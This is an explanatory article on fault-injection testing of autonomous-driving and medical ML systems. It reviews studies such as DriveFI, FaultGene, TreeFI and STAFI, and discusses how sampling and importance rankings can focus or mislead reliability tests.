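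Without changing the code, researchers can also corrupt the data one module sends to the next, as the tool DriveFI does for self-driving software. For example, they might delete a pedestrian from the detector's list of objects. They don't need to know which bug might cause such an error, but this method can create errors that no real bug would produce.

To study timing faults, researchers delay, drop or reorder messages. Shrestha and Papadopoulos shifted recorded signals, while Pham and colleagues added objects to the scene and let the software slow down by itself. The second method takes more work, but it captures how these systems tend to be slowest in heavy traffic, which a fixed delay would not.

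### Why the real frequency is hard to estimate

To estimate how often a bug causes a wrong decision, an engineer needs to know how often its trigger occurs and how often the system masks the resulting error. Studies of bugs usually count repairs, and neither frequency can be worked out from those counts.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) made an early count of bugs in Apollo and Autoware. They searched the projects' code changes for words such as "fix" and "bug", read the results, and classified 499 bugs by 13 root causes. The total depends on the counting rules, since Autoware had 256 bugs by their main count but 211 without duplicates.

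The 2025 study by Chen, Huai and colleagues covers 1,331 repairs to the same two systems, some earlier and some later. The table shows some types of repair as percentages of each system's total.

| Type of repair | Apollo | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 9.2 | 27.3 |
| Flow of data through the program | 11.2 | 14.4 |
| Connections between modules | 12.4 | 4.6 |
| Configuration | 7.2 | 7.4 |
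| Documentation | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Processing data in real time | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The differences partly reflect how the projects work. Autoware has a larger planning module and accepts more outside contributions, which could explain its many planning repairs. The low figures for real-time processing don't prove that timing bugs are rare, because developers may find them harder to reproduce and repair. The study includes only repairs that changed a single file, so it leaves out bugs that needed changes in more than one file.

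Other software has a different mix of bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a study of 235 bugs in Openpilot, of which 31% concerned the connection to particular car models and 26% concerned planning and control.

These counts include only known bugs. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a tool that generates difficult driving scenarios in simulation, exposed 17 previously unknown bugs in Autoware. It also found three in the simulator, so a simulated crash isn't always caused by the driving software.

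Records of actual use can help estimate how often software fails, but only for the software and conditions they cover. If a fleet drives a million hours without a software failure, the true rate is probably below three per million hours, with 95% confidence. An update can introduce a new bug, and a change elsewhere can trigger an old one more often. Anthropic's routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. After a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers, the bug affected 16% of them in the worst hour.

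## When does a wrong output become a road hazard?

A driving system can produce a wrong output and still drive safely, so researchers test the whole system in a closed loop to find out whether a fault endangers anyone. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) did this with two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. Its tool, DriveFI, injected thousands of random faults without causing a hazard, then found hundreds of dangerous faults by carefully choosing when to inject them.

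### Why most wrong outputs do no harm

Production driving systems repeat their calculations 60 to 100 times a second, according to Jha and colleagues, so a new output soon replaces a wrong one, and a transient error has little time to affect the brakes or steering. Suppose a wrong throttle command adds 2 m/s² of acceleration. In a thirtieth of a second the car gains 0.07 m/s, which later commands easily correct, but in four seconds it gains 8 m/s (29 km/h).

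Filters weaken many of the remaining errors. Tracking software combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones:

estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K is between 0 and 1. If the software predicts that a pedestrian is 40 metres away, a faulty measurement of 80 metres with K = 0.2 raises the estimate only to 48. The price is that the software also reacts more slowly to a real change. Another piece of software then smooths the commands to avoid sudden movements.

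The car can also correct an error after acting on it. In one simulation, DriveFI corrupted the throttle command for 30 camera frames in a row. The car sped up, the software detected the extra speed, and additional braking removed it. In another run, 30 corrupted frames came too late in the drive for the car to slow down in time.

Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, found that the controller masked 99.1% to 99.8% of the perception faults they tested in a closed loop. But new calculations can't correct a flipped bit in a stored weight. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found that the effects of the same corruption can vary greatly with the driving situation.

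### Room to stop

Jha and colleagues measure how much error a situation allows with the safety potential, δ:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel before it reaches the nearest object in its path, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop when braking as hard as is comfortable. The car is safe while δ is above zero in both directions, along the road and sideways. Lane boundaries count as objects, so drifting out of the lane also makes δ negative.

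In the main DriveFI example, the car is travelling at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h) on a freeway when a human-driven car starts to move into its lane. This cuts δ from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, DriveFI raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car accelerates, δ falls below zero, and even maximum braking can no longer prevent a crash.

A rough calculation shows why the timing of the fault matters. On a straight road, a car with speed v and deceleration a stops in v²/2a. At about 33.5 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs 112 metres. An extra 0.3 m/s adds 2 metres, which uses up the whole margin. A few seconds earlier, when the margin was 20 metres, it would have taken almost 3 m/s of extra speed to use it up, so the same fault would probably have caused no hazard.

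The calculation also suggests that the update rate matters a lot. To gain 0.3 m/s in a thirtieth of a second, the car would need 9 m/s² of extra acceleration, more than an ordinary car can produce. But in the DriveFI experiments, new sensor data arrived only 7.5 times a second, and 2.3 m/s² is enough to gain that speed between updates. The experiments may therefore make single-frame faults look more dangerous than they would be in a system that updates more often.

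The safety potential is a cautious measure because it treats the nearest object as if it might stop instantly, although a car ahead usually keeps moving. A negative value means only that a crash has become possible.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes an earlier way to find situations in which an error matters. The researchers simulated an emergency braking system twice, once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. A car moving fast and close to an obstacle crashes even with the perfect classifier, while a slow car far from the obstacle stays safe for the whole simulation even with the one that is always wrong. A misclassification can decide the outcome only in situations between these extremes, so the researchers limited their search for misclassified images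 to those situations.

### Predicting which faults matter

DriveFI had 41 types of fault to choose from. Each sets one module's output to an extreme or wrong value for a single camera frame, for example by commanding full throttle or full braking, or by making an obstacle disappear. One Apollo scenario has 2,400 frames, which gives 41 × 2,400 = 98,400 faults to try. At nine minutes per simulated drive, trying them all would take 615 days.

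To avoid most of these drives, Jha and colleagues predicted each fault's effect with a causal Bayesian network. Its arrows follow the data through the driving software, from the car's model of its surroundings to the planned commands, the smoothed commands and the car's motion. The network covers three successive time steps. Each variable has a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it. They estimated the weights from simulated drives, some with random faults and some with none.

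The search works as follows:

1. Simulate the scenario once without faults and record every variable in every frame.
2. Pick a frame and a fault. In the network, set the faulty variable to its wrong value and delete the arrows that point to it.
3. Calculate the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next time step.
4. Use these to work out the new stopping distance and δ.
5. Select the fault if δ was above zero without it and is zero or below with it.

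Deleting the arrows in step 2 makes the prediction causal. Normally, a high throttle setting is evidence of a clear road, because the planner accelerates when the road is clear. A fault that forces the throttle open provides no such evidence, but without the deletion the network could wrongly infer that the car has plenty of room.

The search took less than four hours and selected 561 faults from three city scenarios totalling 7,200 frames. Simulating all 561 then took the researchers about 54 hours. Of these runs, 460 (82%) produced a hazard, which they defined as coming within one metre of the nearest obstacle ahead or leaving the lane. The 460 faults came from only 68 frames. Jha and colleagues describe 95% of the hazards as accidents with a pedestrian, but some may have been near misses, since any distance under one metre counted.

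In many of the dangerous frames, the software was first detecting a pedestrian or had just started to brake. The most harmful faults made the pedestrian disappear in the first case and made the car accelerate in the second. Missing lane markings were dangerous only in bends with no car ahead to follow. The search selected no faults in the scenario where all the other vehicles were in another lane.

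The paper reports that the method is 3,690 times faster than exhaustive testing, which is 615 days divided by four hours. This overstates the speedup. The 615 days cover only one scenario, and the four hours leave out the simulations. Testing all three scenarios exhaustively would take 1,845 days, compared with 58 hours for the search and simulations together, so the method is about 760 times faster, before counting the drives needed to train the network. The saving is still very large, but nobody simulated all the faults that the network rejected, so it is unclear how many dangerous ones it missed.

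DriveFI is now seven years old, and its network depends on a driving system with separate modules. DriveFI would be harder to apply to a single neural network that turns images directly into steering commands, because that design has few intermediate variables for the arrows to connect.

### What zero hazards in 5,000 runs can show

The 5,000 random fault injections took several weeks and included 2,400 runs with bit flips in the graphics chip that ran NVIDIA's system. About 1.9% of these flips changed a driving command without causing a hazard, and 7.35% crashed or froze the software, which a backup system would have to handle. A few hazards occurred in separate tests that held one output at a wrong value for 10 to 100 frames.

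Zero hazards does not mean zero risk. If each random fault causes a hazard with probability p, the chance of seeing none in 5,000 independent runs is

(1 − p)^5000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0006, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 0.06%, or roughly one fault in 1,700. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. Lowering it to one in a million would require 3 million runs, which would take a single computer 51 years at nine minutes per run.

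The limit applies per fault, not per hour of driving, and only to the mix of faults and situations in the test. If a car had one such fault every 1,000 hours, a rate of 0.06% would mean six hazards in 10 million hours.

That mixture makes the contrast between 0 and 460 hazards less informative than it looks. The three city scenarios contain 295,200 candidate faults, of which at least 460, or 0.16%, are dangerous. Drawing 5,000 of these candidates at random would produce about eight hazards on average, and the chance of finding none would be below 1 in 2,000. But the random campaign drew largely on other faults. Its bit flips affected NVIDIA's system on freeways, while the selected faults affected Apollo in city traffic and forced whole outputs to wrong values. The selected faults were both better timed and more severe, so the comparison can't separate the effects of timing and severity.

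### False perceptions at a junction

A more recent framework, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, alters the information that passes from a car's perception software to its control software, without specifying which component failed. It calls the results hallucinations. In its simulation, a car has to cross a street without traffic lights while five cars with the right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. The control software predicts gaps in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach one.

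The researchers ran 8,695 crossings without hallucinations and 9,661 with them. About 1.3% of the first group and 3.9% of the second ended in a collision (calculated from the study's statistics). The table compares the odds of a collision under each hallucination with the odds without hallucinations.

| Hallucination | What the control software receives | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | one crossing car is absent | 5.2 times |
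| Blind region | all cars within a strip 40° to 60° wide are absent | 4.9 times |
| Angular drift | every car appears rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times |
| Phantom | a car that doesn't exist | 2.2 times |
| Latency | positions that are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.8 times |
| Linear drift | distances to the junction that are wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 times, possibly by chance |

Failing to detect a car is the most dangerous error, probably because the software then treats an occupied space as a gap. A falsely detected car more often makes it wait.

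The exact effects depend heavily on this particular junction. Rotating the positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, but rotating them to the left had no clear effect, probably because all the traffic came from one side. A delay of 0.29 seconds also had no clear effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds, in which a car at 54 km/h travels almost 9 metres, tripled the odds.

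Hallucinations with a set probability of 1% or 5% did not measurably increase the odds of a collision, but at 50% the odds were 8.5 times as high as normal. In half of the runs, the software made one random draw at the start to decide whether the hallucination would be present throughout. Averaged over the five probabilities tested, only about 18% of these runs should have contained a hallucination, so the table probably understates the danger of one that is present.

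The study's other measure, the smallest distance to a crossing car, is harder to trust. In the runs with a single draw, it averaged 1.73 metres less than the normal 8.62 metres. But if only 18% of those runs contained a hallucination, hallucinations could have reduced the average by at most 1.57 metres, and only if the distance fell to zero in every affected run. The reduction was also nearly the same at a hallucination probability of 1% (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres). Something else probably differed between the two groups of runs. The collision results look more reliable because they rose with the probability of a hallucination.

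### A real computer in the loop

Both studies ran the driving software on development computers or laptops. A car's own computer is usually less powerful, and its delays can change how a fault spreads. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the driving software on the kind of computer used in cars, while another machine simulates the road.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses such a set-up. A workstation sends simulated camera images ten times a second to a small NVIDIA Jetson computer, which returns driving commands 100 times a second. The researchers can delay or drop images, shift a camera's assumed position, or flip bits while the processor or graphics chip is working. The table shows how often, in percent, a driving system with separate perception, planning and control modules completed its task when some camera images were missing.

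| Task | 1% of images dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100.0 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

Overtaking suffers most because it depends on an up-to-date view of the other vehicles. In the recorded-data tests described earlier, losing more than half of its lidar scans had only a small effect on Apollo's predictions. The systems and sensors are different, but the contrast suggests that prediction errors alone may not show how much dropped data affects driving.

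Bit flips did the least damage in the perception module, more in planning and the most in control. This fits the account of masking above, because a perception error has to get through tracking, planning and control before it affects the wheels, while a control error reaches them almost directly.

FaultGene is a language model that writes the test programs. An engineer gives it an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault, including when the fault starts and how severe it is. The model then writes a version of the scenario that includes the fault's effects. Yuan and Kurdahi fine-tuned it on 600 combinations of scenario and fault and tested it on 200 others. For the system with separate modules, 96% of the programs compiled, and 93% of those ran to the end, so about 89% were usable. About 55% were usable when written by a language model without this training and refinement.

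The three tasks had nearly the same order of difficulty in the generated tests as in tests engineers prepared by hand, but success rates differed. With 10% of images dropped, the system completed 62.3% of the generated overtaking tests and 54.6% of the hand-made ones. The generated tests therefore seem good enough to find weak points, but not to estimate how often a car would fail.

FaultGene also speeds up a whole test campaign much less than it speeds up preparation. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault, a factor of 72. But 1,000 test runs still take 200 hours, because the hardware has to run in real time. For that many runs covering 20 types of fault, the total falls from 440 hours to 203, a factor of about 2.2. Further savings would have to come from running fewer tests, as DriveFI's selection does.

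### What simulation leaves out

A simulation can reveal only the dangers that its scenarios allow. In DriveFI's scenarios, no vehicle drove behind the car, and the researchers measured only the distance to obstacles ahead and the position in the lane. A fault that made the car brake hard for no reason could therefore hardly count as a hazard, though on a busy road it could cause a rear-end collision. These choices partly explain the low share of dangerous faults.

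The definition of a bad outcome also varies between studies. Jha and colleagues counted clearances under one metre, the hallucination study counted collisions, and Yuan and Kurdahi counted unfinished tasks. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which tests Apollo, also counts blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to arrive. A car that stops safely at the roadside would pass under the first two definitions but fail under the others, so the studies' percentages are not comparable.

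In the same test of Apollo, a violation counts as caused by a fault only if the car drove safely in that scenario without the fault. The comparison is needed because simulated cars sometimes crash anyway, as they did in 1.3% of the fault-free crossings at the junction. The test also injects faults that share a cause, which tests of one sensor at a time miss. For example, strong sunlight can overexpose the camera and weaken the lidar at the same moment.

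Simplified physics can also make a dangerous fault look safe. The equations that DriveFI uses to select faults ignore skidding, slopes and road conditions. If a wet road halves the available braking, the stopping distance in the freeway example doubles from 112 to 224 metres, and faults that DriveFI rejected could become dangerous. Hegde and colleagues warn that CARLA, the simulator used in FaultGene and in DriveFI's tests of Apollo, often oversimplifies how vehicles move.

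The junction study leaves out even more. Its perception data come from the simulator's record of where the cars are, with some error added, and its control software is deliberately simple. A real system might notice that a car had vanished between two frames and keep tracking it. Hardware-in-the-loop tests add realistic computing delays, but their cameras, roads and other drivers are still simulated.

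None of these tests measures how often a real car is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous. DriveFI's 68 critical frames are 0.9% of the frames in the three city scenarios, but the researchers wrote those scenarios, and the share ranged from zero in one to almost 2% in another. A robotaxi among pedestrians would be in such situations far more often than a truck on an empty freeway, and only records of real driving can show the actual rates.

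## How does knowing the most important components focus the tests, and when does it mislead?

A car's neural network can have millions of weights, and any bit in any of them could flip at any moment of a drive, so nobody can test every fault. Testing a random sample shows how often faults cause failures on average. Concentrating on the components that seem most important finds dangerous faults faster, as DriveFI did by picking moments when the car had little room to stop. However, this approach can miss dangers that the ranking doesn't capture.

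### How many random tests are enough

Estimating an average failure rate takes fewer tests than one might expect. The usual formula comes from Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Here n is the number of tests, N the number of possible faults, e the margin of error and p the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Engineers who don't know p use 0.5, because this gives the largest n. With a margin of one percentage point and a very large N, the formula becomes

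n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604

Once the number of possible faults is large, it hardly affects how many tests are needed. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) needed 16,625 tests for a network with 17 million possible faults and 16,639 for one with 141 million. They used 99% confidence, which requires more tests than a lower confidence level. The margin of error matters far more than the number of possible faults, since halving it takes four times as many tests.

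A sample of this size reveals little about rare faults. Suppose that one possible fault in a million makes a car accelerate towards a pedestrian. The chance that 9,604 random tests include at least one such fault is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^9,604 = 0.0096

or about 1%.

The same sample also does not reliably show which part of a network is weakest. In the smaller network that Ruospo and colleagues tested, the first layer has so few weights that only 27 of the 16,625 tests would fall in it. With 27 tests, the margin of error for that layer could reach 25 percentage points. To compare layers and bit positions, engineers have to sample each one separately, which would take 4.9 million tests for this network.

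Ruospo and colleagues reduced that to 207,837 by estimating p for each bit position. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a weight almost never matters, so p is close to 0 and the formula requires few tests. They checked the method by injecting all 17 million faults, which took 37 days. The sampled results had an average margin of error of 0.08 percentage points per layer.

### Sampling by value

A flip of the highest exponent bit makes 0.5 enormous but 3.0 almost zero, so the bit's position alone does not determine the damage. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use this to reduce the number of tests further. For each layer and bit position, their method works as follows:

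1. Record how often each value occurs when the network runs without faults.
2. Divide the values into ranges within which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. A regression tree, a simple model that splits data at the most informative points, chooses the boundaries.
3. Give each range a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on how much a flip changes the number.
4. Allocate tests to each range in proportion to W × √(r × (1 − r)), where W is the share of values in that range.
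5. Run the tests, then multiply each range's failure rate by its W and add the results.

For example, suppose 80% of the values lie in a range with a risk score of 0.01 and 20% in a range with a score of 0.5. The formula assigns 44% of the tests to the common range and 56% to the risky one. If flips then change the network's answer in 1% and 50% of those tests, respectively, the estimated failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. Counting all tests equally would give 28%, because the method tests the risky range more often than it occurs.

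On ResNet8, a small image classifier, TreeFI needed 34,934 tests and 28 minutes for faults in temporary values, while an earlier statistical method needed 740,354 tests and more than seven hours. Testing all 9.4 million faults showed that TreeFI's estimates were within the target of one percentage point and at least as accurate as the earlier method's. The largest saving was a factor of 72, for an image transformer. Savings were smaller for stored weights, which vary less, ranging from a factor of 6 to 18.

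The allocation can become too selective. When Bires and colleagues made the risk score jump sharply from near 0 to near 1, most settings no longer met the one-point target. They also injected only single-bit flips and counted any change in the predicted class as a failure. TreeFI therefore reduces the work needed to estimate how often such flips change an answer, but it cannot identify which changes would be dangerous.

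### Scoring weights

An importance score is a number that shows how much a system's output depends on one of its parts. For a weight w, a common score is

(g × w)²

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as the weight changes. Deleting the weight would change the error by roughly g × w, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.01, while a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.0004. One calculation scores every weight at once, so this is much faster than testing them individually.

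Researchers developed the score to decide which weights they could delete from a network. It is less suited to bit flips, because the gradient predicts only the effect of small changes and the score does not depend on which bit flips.

### Scoring inputs

*Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems* (Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo, 2020) describes several ways to calculate the importance of inputs such as sensor readings. An analyst can remove an input, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy drops. A faster method is to keep the model and shuffle the input's values, for instance by giving each patient another patient's oxygen reading. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the accuracy an input adds over every order in which the inputs could be added to the model.

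These methods can give completely different results for the same sensors. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients without an oxygen reading and for 90% with one. Two probes, A and B, always give the same reading, and the trained model happens to use only A.

| Method | Importance of A | Importance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one probe and retrain | 0 points | 0 points |
| Shuffle one probe's readings | 10 points or more | 0 points |
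| Shapley value | 5 points | 5 points |

Retraining gives both probes a score of zero because each can replace the other. Shuffling gives A all the credit, although another training run could have produced a model that uses B instead. The Shapley values split the credit because whichever probe is added first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing. They are the most informative here but take the most computation, since an exact calculation needs a separate model for every combination of inputs. Three inputs need 8 models and 20 need about a million, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

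Rengasamy and colleagues combined the importance scores from several methods. This reduced the error in the scores by 15% on artificial data, where the true importance of every input was known. Their procedure calls for inputs that overlap little, because overlap can make the scores arbitrary, but safety-critical systems often have overlapping sensors by design. Unlike the same-decision probability, none of these scores depends on the decision threshold, so an input can strongly affect average accuracy and still rarely change an alert.

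### Scoring modules

When a system uses several neural networks together, engineers may want to know which one to fix first. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, studied a rail-inspection system in which a detector finds objects near the track and passes signs and signals to five classifiers, one of which reads speed limits. They ran the system on clean images and on copies with simulated fog, snow, blur and other damage. Each module had to follow a rule. For example, the detector was not allowed to report new objects in the damaged image, and a classifier had to give the same label as it gave for the clean one.

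A run counts as failed if any module breaks its rule. SETA calculates the share of failed runs in which each module broke its rule, then divides each share by the sum of the shares to get the module's score. If the detector broke its rule in 80 of 100 failed runs and a classifier in 40, their scores would be 0.67 and 0.33. In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10.

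These scores are a better guide to where problems appear than to where they start. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the sign classifier never runs, and SETA's procedure counts this against the classifier too. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their records show what happened in each module but not what caused it. The published scores also call for some caution because, for changes in brightness, the scores of three modules add up to 1.05, though those of all six should add up to 1.

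In a method called TIARA, Hegde and colleagues rank faults with a test that needs little computation, then examine the worst ones with a test that needs much more. In the first stage, they flipped the most significant bit of each of the 7.94 million weights in YOLOP, one at a time. They ran the damaged network on three still images per scenario and measured how far its estimate of the lane's centre moved. In the second stage, they simulated 23-second drives with 1,000 of the worst faults in each of nine combinations of road and weather.

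Ranking the faults took about 6,600 hours of computing, and the simulated drives took 33. Simulating a drive for every fault would have taken at least 264,000 hours, about 40 times as long as both stages together. The drives were still necessary because the car's controller masked nearly all the high-ranked faults. Those faults caused two lane departures in daylight, three at night and nine in rain. In a separate test of an emergency lane-keeping function, two high-ranked faults pushed the car out of its lane and no low-ranked fault did. This supports the ranking, though two cases are weak evidence.

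The ranking applies only to finding lanes. Faults in layers 15 to 33 never moved the estimated lane centre, so TIARA left those layers out of the drives. But some of them mainly help YOLOP detect objects and drivable road. A fault there might hide a pedestrian without changing the lane estimate. An engineer who used this ranking to decide which weights to protect would leave those layers unprotected.

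### Two sensors and a processor

Reliability engineers have a standard score for components called Birnbaum importance, after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum. It is the probability that the system fails if the component has failed, minus the probability that the system fails if the component works.

Suppose a braking system has one processor and two sensors, and needs only one of the sensors to work. On any trip, each sensor fails with probability 1% and the processor with probability 0.1%. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The whole system fails on about 0.11% of trips, and the processor fails in about 91% of those cases.

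The Birnbaum importance of the processor is almost 1, since the system nearly always works with it and never works without it. For each sensor it is about 0.01, because losing one sensor matters only if the other fails too. An engineer would reasonably spend the budget on a better processor.

Now suppose one in ten sensor failures has a common cause, such as mud covering both sensors or a fault in their shared power supply. Each sensor still fails on 1% of trips.

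| Cause of system failure | All sensor failures independent | One in ten has a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors fail separately | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| Both sensors fail from a common cause | none | 0.1% |
| Processor fails | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 0.11% | 0.21% |

The sensors now add about 0.11% to the risk, slightly more than the processor, and the system fails almost twice as often. When one sensor has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 11%, up from 1%. A third sensor of the same kind, blocked by the same mud, would barely help, but a separate power supply or a different mounting position might.

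Tests that break one component at a time miss this change, so the engineer has to think of the common cause and include it as a separate event. That event's importance is then almost 1, like the processor's. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of one in ten, which is hard to measure because sensors rarely fail together.

### A search for two dangerous bits

A ranking of weights can also fail to find the dangerous faults. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Supercombo, the neural network that predicts the car's path in Openpilot. Their method, STAFI, looks for pairs of bit flips that would make the car behave dangerously, out of more than 53 billion possible pairs. They chose pairs because common error-correcting memory cannot repair a double flip. The study covers both deliberate and accidental flips, which have the same simulated effects.

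The search for the bits uses recorded drives. It scores every weight by (g × w)² and keeps the top 100. It then flips candidate bits in these weights one at a time and measures how far the predicted path moves in a chosen direction, such as forwards for unwanted acceleration or sideways for unwanted steering. It keeps the bit with the largest effect and repeats the process to find a second bit.

The researchers then simulated drives in which the car approached another vehicle at 35 miles per hour. The other vehicle cruised round a bend, slowed down, stopped or cut in. STAFI waited until the planned error would be dangerous, then flipped both bits. For an unwanted acceleration, for example, it waited until the gap was short and shrinking. The fault lasted until the end of the run. The researchers ran each combination of five fault types and four scenarios 20 times, for a total of 400 runs.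 The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Bits flipped | Timing | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | random | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random among the top 50 weights | random | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random among the top 20 weights | random | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Found by the search | random | 31 | 68 | 21.5 | 59 |
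| Random among the top 50 weights | chosen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Found by the search | chosen | 42.25 | 76 | 24.5 | 61 |

Flipping bits in the 50 top-ranked weights was no more dangerous than flipping none, even with carefully chosen timing. The search produced unsafe following distances in 42% of runs and lane departures in 76%. The choice of bits mattered much more than the timing. But the "random" times all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead, so the comparison probably understates the effect of timing.

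Zhao and colleagues conclude that ranking by gradient fails to identify the faults that matter for safety, but their evidence is mixed. They flipped only sign bits in the top-ranked weights, while their search could also flip exponent bits, which can change a weight far more. The search also started from the 100 top-ranked weights, so the ranking may have been useful as a first filter. Flipping random exponent bits in the top 50 weights would show how much of the difference in results comes from the type of bit. Still, the gradient score should predict the effect of a sign flip fairly well, and those flips caused almost no hazards, which suggests that a fault can have a large effect on average error without being dangerous.

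Bits chosen to steer the car to the right caused a lane departure in every run, typically within about 1.3 seconds, while bits chosen to accelerate it caused forward collisions in 44% of runs. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on a newer version of Openpilot, which has a different network and stores weights in 16 bits. On that version, the bits chosen by the search caused unsafe following distances in 35% of runs and lane departures in 50%, compared with 0% and 2.5% for the top 50 weights.

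### What can happen and how often

STAFI searches for the worst pairs of bits it can find, so its hazard rates are not estimates of how often bit flips endanger drivers. Even if each of the 400 runs used a different pair, they tested fewer than one in 100 million of the possible pairs. The random flips are a better guide to frequency, and only about 0.5% of those runs had an unsafe following distance.

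An estimate of how often bit flips cause hazards needs three numbers:

hazards per hour = flips per hour × share of flips that could be dangerous × share of driving time when they would be

Suppose a car's memory had one unrepaired double flip per million hours, a figure invented for illustration. If 0.5% of these flips caused a hazard, the car would have one hazard per 200 million hours. This would probably overestimate the rate in ordinary driving, because every run in the experiment involved an approach to another vehicle.

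The type of memory also matters. Error-correcting memory can fix one flipped bit per word, so it repairs two flips in separate words, and the search, as the paper describes it, doesn't require both bits to be in the same word. The experiment assumes that the car keeps driving, but even if both flips are in the same word, the hardware can still report the error, and the car could then hand control to the driver or reload the network.

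The paper's main claim, that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative, also needs care. The figure apparently comes from adding STAFI's two hazard rates, 42.25% and 76%, and dividing by the same sum for the top 20 weights, 3% plus 1%. But lane departures occurred in 1% of runs without any fault, so a quarter of that 4% has nothing to do with bit flips.

A worst-case search is still useful because it proves that two flipped bits can make this system leave its lane or hit the car in front. The 9,604 random tests described above could easily miss such a pair. Engineers can use the result to decide which weights to protect or what a safety monitor should catch. They can also estimate the overall failure rate from a focused test if they know how much more often than chance they picked each kind of fault, because they can then correct for it. TreeFI does this by multiplying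 each range's failure rate by that range's share of the values.

### Inputs that can replace each other

When several inputs carry the same information, removing them one at a time can make each look unimportant. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals*, trained a network called CARMEN on ten signals from operating rooms and intensive care, including heart activity, blood pressure and breathing. CARMEN turns whichever signals are available into a list of numbers, and a simple final layer, trained separately for each task, uses that list to make a prediction.

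One task was to detect dangerously low blood oxygen. Removing the signal for exhaled carbon dioxide, airway pressure or air flow made no significant difference, and AUROC rose by up to 0.013. Lee and colleagues suggest that the three signals carry redundant information. The task had data from only 167 patients, so a small drop in performance could have gone unnoticed.

The researchers removed only one signal at a time. An engineer who ranked the signals by those results would put all three at the bottom and might conclude that none needs protection. But all three describe air moving through the same breathing circuit, so a disconnected tube could disturb them together, just as mud can cover both sensors. The robot's arm-position input similarly seemed useless until a camera failed.

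Other signals had no substitute. AUROC fell by 0.303 when the researchers removed measurements of pressure inside the skull from the inputs to a model that predicts dangerous rises in that pressure, and by 0.152 when they removed pulmonary artery pressure from the inputs to a model that detects low output from the heart.

Testing pairs of inputs as well as single inputs would find some of these hidden dependencies. This is practical for sensors, since ten signals have only 45 pairs. But YOLOP's 7.94 million weights have about 32 trillion pairs, so engineers would have to limit the weight tests to groups that a single event could damage, such as weights stored on the same memory chip.

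### Removing an input before or after training

In most of their tests, Lee and colleagues removed a signal and then retrained the model's final layer. These tests show how well a hospital could manage if it never had the signal, but not what happens when a sensor fails during use and the model has not been retrained.

Suppose a model averages the readings of two identical sensors and raises an alert if the result is at least 1.5. Both read 2, so the alert fires. If one sensor fails and the software substitutes its usual value of 0, the average falls to 1 and there is no alert. A model retrained with only the other sensor would use that reading alone, score 2 and raise the alert, so the lost sensor has zero importance under the retraining test.

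CARMEN's developers found little difference between removing a signal with and without retraining the model. They tested how well it predicted long intensive care stays in 663 patients with four recorded signals. With retraining, removing arterial blood pressure lowered AUROC from 0.737 to 0.708, and removing any other signal had no clear effect. Without retraining, AUROC fell by 0.005 to 0.032, depending on the signal removed. Lee and colleagues attribute this tolerance of missing signals to the training data, in which most patients lacked some of them. A model trained only on complete records could lose much more AUROC.

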